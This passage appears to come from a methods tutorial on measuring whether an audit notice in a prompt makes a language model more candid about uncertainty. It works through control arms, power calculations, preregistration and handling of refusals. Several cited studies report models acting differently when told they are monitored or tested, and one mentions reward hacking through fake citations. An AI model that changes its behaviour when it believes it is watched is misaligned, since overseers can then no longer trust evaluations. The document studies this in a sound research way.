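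Differences in answer length can also produce an effect. If each sentence has a 5% chance of expressing doubt, 40% of ten-sentence answers will contain at least one doubt, and so will 51% of fourteen-sentence answers. An audit sentence that only made the model write more would therefore seem to make it more candid. Reporting the rate per sentence alongside the rate per answer would reveal this. Comparing only answers of similar length would not be safe, because the audit sentence affects length, so the comparison would again select answers after the treatment.

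## A complete design worked through with numbers

With all the controls, the audit experiment has six arms. All figures here are invented. The experimenter asks a model 200 factual questions that it answers with mixed confidence, such as how many people lived in Lisbon in 1700. Every prompt begins with "Answer the question in two or three sentences," and in five arms another sentence follows. A second model, which does not see the added sentence, judges whether each answer admits uncertainty.

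| Arm | Added sentence | Answers admitting uncertainty | Audit arm minus this arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | None | 30% | +14 |
| Neutral | "The questions follow alphabetical order." | 36% | +8 |
| Archive | "Someone will archive your answers." | 37% | +7 |
| Denial | "Nobody will audit your answers." | 41% | +3 |
| Audit | "Someone will audit your answers." | 44% | – |
| Direct request | "If you are unsure, say so in your answer." | 85% | −41 |

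The neutral, archive, denial and audit arms each have 20 variants by several writers, and the table shows one from each. Another audit variant might be "A colleague is going to check what you write." The original prompt needs only one text because it is the prompt a developer already uses.

The direct request is the positive control. It raised the share to 85%, which shows that the model can admit uncertainty much more often and that the second model recognises these admissions. A milder request that raised the share to about 40% would better test whether the experiment can detect an effect of 7 points.

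### Choosing the comparison

A developer who wants to know what the audit sentence would do to this prompt needs the 14-point difference. A sentence about alphabetical order accounts for 6 of those points, which leaves 8 for the content of the audit sentence. The audit sentence adds 7 points over the archive sentence, which also says that someone will handle the model's answers, and only 3 over the denial, which also mentions an audit.

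The smallest estimate may not be the most accurate, because the denial can itself change the model's answers. In this example, the denial raises admissions 5 points above the neutral sentence, perhaps because the word "audit" makes the model more careful even in a denial, or because the model treats an unprompted denial as suspicious. In either case, comparing the audit with the denial subtracts part of the effect of announcing an audit. A denial could also inflate the estimate. If it made the model careless and admissions fell to 25%, the audit would seem to add 19 points, although it adds only 8 compared with the neutral sentence.

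Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, relied on a denial of monitoring as their control. They ran 100 debates between GPT-5.2 agents and measured how much the agents' vocabulary diversified from the first round to the last. Diversity rose by 24.9% when the prompt announced that university researchers were monitoring the debate, and by 20.6% when the prompt emphatically denied any monitoring. Every arm mentioned monitoring, so the gap could come from the announcement, the denial or both. The gap was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

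Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, used comparisons much like those in the table. They sent harmful requests to four open models in six languages. A note announcing a scored safety test raised refusals by 13.8 percentage points over a prompt with no note. A note about logging for service quality raised them by 2.5 points, and one about logging and review by a safety team raised them by 7.1. Mentioning the review therefore raised refusals by 4.6 points more than mentioning logging alone (95% interval 3.6 to 5.7).

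That last comparison provides the most information about the effect of being checked, although the review note also mentions usage policies, and that mention alone could prompt refusals. The review note produced more refusals than the logging note in all 24 combinations of model and language, so a quirk of one English phrase probably doesn't explain the difference. But Garg and colleagues wrote only one text per condition and translated it, and their interval reflects variation between requests, not between wordings.

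An irrelevant sentence does not always shift the answers. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, measured how often a small Qwen model kept following an instruction that the user had withdrawn. The model still followed it in 13.5% of cases without a reminder, 14.0% with an irrelevant note and 8.7% with a note recording the withdrawal. Zhu had to include the irrelevant note to learn that it had no detectable effect.

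In the audit experiment, the archive arm is the best main comparison for testing whether the prospect of a check makes the model more candid. It may understate the effect somewhat, because people can check an archive later.

### How many variants

Suppose that the share of answers admitting uncertainty varies between variants of the same arm with a standard deviation of 6 points. With 20 variants per arm, the standard error of the difference between two arms is

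√(2 × 6²/20) = √3.6 ≈ 1.9 points

The 7-point difference is 3.7 standard errors from zero, and the 3-point difference is 1.6. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points at the 5% level, the experimenter needs

2 × 6² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 3² ≈ 63 variants per arm

Here 1.96 is the number of standard errors a result must reach to be significant, and 0.84 is the extra margin needed for an 80% chance of reaching it.

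| Variants per arm | Standard error | 95% interval for 7 points | 95% interval for 3 points | Chance of detecting 7 | Chance of detecting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | −9.6 to 23.6 | −13.6 to 19.6 | 13% | 6% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 3.3 to 10.7 | −0.7 to 6.7 | 96% | 35% |
| 63 | 1.1 | 4.9 to 9.1 | 0.9 to 5.1 | over 99% | 80% |

An experimenter with one variant per arm could not estimate the 8.5, because a single text gives no information about how much texts differ. If 9 of the 36 squared points of variance between variants were sampling noise from asking each question once, asking every question 50 times would cut that noise variance to 0.18. A standard error based on noise alone would then be 0.6 points, and both differences would look highly significant.

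With 20 variants, asking every question ten times would lower the standard error only from 1.9 to 1.7. Doubling the number of variants instead would lower it to 1.3 with a fifth as many model calls.

Matched pairs can achieve the same precision without more answers. If each audit sentence has a counterpart in the denial arm that differs by one word, and the shares within pairs correlate at 0.5, the standard error is again 1.3 points. The 3-point difference would then be significant, and 32 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

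These calculations cover only the 200 questions in the experiment. If the audit effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, generalising to similar questions raises the standard error only from 1.9 to 2.0.

### From the pilot to the registration

The pilot comes first, mainly to find saturated questions. In one condition of *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), for example, a model nearly always chose the safe option under both framings of a decision, so the measured effect of framing was close to zero.

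The pilot also gives a rough first estimate of the standard deviation between variants. If five variants in each of two arms give an estimate of 6 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 11. If it is 8, detecting a 3-point difference would take 112 variants per arm instead of 63. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) reports that the items added after a five-item pilot varied more than the first five, so the experiment was less sensitive than planned.

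The experimenter then fixes the primary contrast, audit against archive, and registers the plan before collecting the main data. The registration files for *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026), an experiment on repeated suggestions by language models, are a good template. They list the hypothesis and what would refute it, the main outcome, the unit of analysis, exclusions, the statistical test, the correction for multiple tests and the stopping rule. For the audit experiment, the plan should also list every variant and the exact model version. Following Lin's workflow, the experimenter could register the pilot first and the final design afterwards.

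A registration is more convincing when outsiders can check its date. In *Visible but Not Avoided*, the first paid request came 38 seconds after one registration, according to timestamps in the researchers' own files. They did not deposit the files with an external registry, which would have provided stronger evidence with little effort.

The stopping rule matters because experimenters can easily add data to an experiment on a language model. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, one difference was +0.054 and significant after 12 items (p = 0.021) but −0.005 after 25, so stopping at 12 would have produced a false finding.

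During data collection, the experimenter sends prompts from all arms in random order. Zhu collected the placebo arm in a separate run and had to check whether the model's behaviour had drifted between runs.

### Refusals and multiple tests

The rates for the six arms are shares of all answers, with refusals included in the total. Suppose the model refuses 5% of the questions in the audit arm and 2% in the archive arm. If every refusal in the audit arm replaced an admission of uncertainty and none in the archive arm did, the true difference would be 12 points. Under the opposite assumption, it would be 5 points. Refusals therefore cannot explain the whole effect.

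Leaving out the refusals could bias the comparison, and experiments on people have the same problem. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which election officials answered 70.5% of emails about voter ID laws from senders with non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those from senders with Latino names. The original researchers also compared how friendly the replies were, but that comparison could be biased because different kinds of officials may have replied to each group.

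Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) show in *Refusal Is Not Scored* how much information a refusal filter can discard. In one test, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Most of the tools they used to score bias treated refusals as harmless, so putting the refusals back often made the model look less biased against North Koreans. They also recommend counting answers that begin with a disclaimer separately from refusals and ordinary answers.

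The filter also needs checking. In a second test by Kashif and colleagues, the original filter caught only 71 of 91 refusals. It missed the other 20 because the model had written "can't" with a curly apostrophe. All 20 concerned North Koreans, and without them the ratio of refusal rates between the two groups would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

If the experimenter plans a single primary contrast, they can test it at the 5% level. To make claims about three contrasts, they can use the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The differences of 8, 7 and 3 points have p-values of about 0.00002, 0.0002 and 0.11, so the first two are significant. Any other comparison is exploratory.

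The correction makes small effects harder to detect. Detecting a 3-point difference at the strictest of the three thresholds takes 84 variants per arm instead of 63. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports a larger loss of power. Its researchers had registered an experiment on 23 models with a 97.5% chance of detecting the expected effect, but first ran it on 12. This lowered the chance to 73%, or 54% at the strictest Holm threshold, and they noticed the drop only after a null result.

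The last step is to repeat the experiment on a second model, which the plan should name. In Helm and Priebe's survey of simulated shoppers, an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model favoured sneakers, while a Qwen model of the same size favoured boots. But if the audit adds 7 points in one model and 2 in another, this does not yet show that the models differ. If the wordings affect the two models independently, the 5-point difference has a standard error of about 2.7, so its 95% interval includes zero.

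### What each pattern of results permits

An experimenter also needs a rule for calling two arms about equal, because a nonsignificant difference is not enough. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) used two one-sided tests with a margin of 5 points. One checks whether the difference is reliably below +5, and the other whether it is reliably above −5. Both succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5.

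With 20 variants per arm, that interval extends 3.1 points in each direction. The archive and neutral arms differ by 1 point, with an interval from −2.1 to 4.1, so they count as about equal. The audit and denial arms differ by 3 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 6.1. The experiment therefore shows neither that this difference exists nor that it is negligible.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
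|---|---|
| The direct request does not raise admissions | None about audits, because the experiment may be unable to detect a change |
| All four other added sentences give about the same rate, above the original prompt | An extra sentence changes the answers, but an audit has little or no specific effect |
| Archive, denial and audit are about equal, and above neutral | Mentioning what happens to the answers matters, whether or not anyone checks them |
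| Denial and audit are about equal, and above archive | Mentioning an audit matters, but announcing or denying it makes little difference |
| Audit is above all the others, which are about equal | The announcement of an audit has a specific effect |
| Denial is below neutral, while audit is about equal to neutral | Denying an audit lowers admissions, but announcing one does little |
| Audit is above archive in one model and about equal in another | The effect exists in the first model and does not generalise to the second |
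| The interval includes both zero and differences beyond the margin | None yet, because the experiment needs more variants |

The comparisons after the first row leave out the direct request. Even the clearest pattern, in which the audit ranks above all the others, would not show why audits matter.

The invented results fall between two rows. The audit clearly raises admissions more than the archive sentence does, but how much of this difference comes from merely mentioning an audit is uncertain. The audit differs significantly from the archive sentence and not from the denial, but that doesn't show that mentioning an audit matters. The blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) warns against this inference, because even results with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005 can differ by chance alone.

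A direct comparison of the denial with the archive sentence gives a difference of 4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 7.7. This suggests that mentioning an audit has some effect of its own, but an experimenter who thought of this comparison only after seeing the results should test it again with new variants.

### A smaller version

The four arms with 20 variants each need 16,000 answers, which may cost less than expected. Zhu paid $17.87 for all the model responses behind the results in *Dead text or binding clause?*. Writing and checking the 80 sentences will often be harder than paying for the answers.

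An experimenter limited to 2,000 answers for the main comparison should keep all 20 variants in both the audit and archive arms and use fewer questions per variant. Each audit variant and its archive counterpart get the same 50 of the 200 questions, and the experimenter rotates the sets so that every question appears equally often. The table compares this design with two other ways to allocate the same 2,000 answers, under the assumptions used above.

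| Variants per arm | Questions per variant | Answers per question | Standard error | Chance of detecting 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 5 | 7.6 points | 15% |
| 5 | 200 | 1 | 3.9 points | 44% |
| 20 | 50 | 1 | 2.6 points | 77% |

Another 400 answers, split between the original prompt and the direct request, would measure the total effect of the audit sentence and provide a positive control. Without the neutral and denial arms, the experimenter could not separate the effect of mentioning an audit from the effect of announcing one. This design would detect a 3-point difference only about one time in five.
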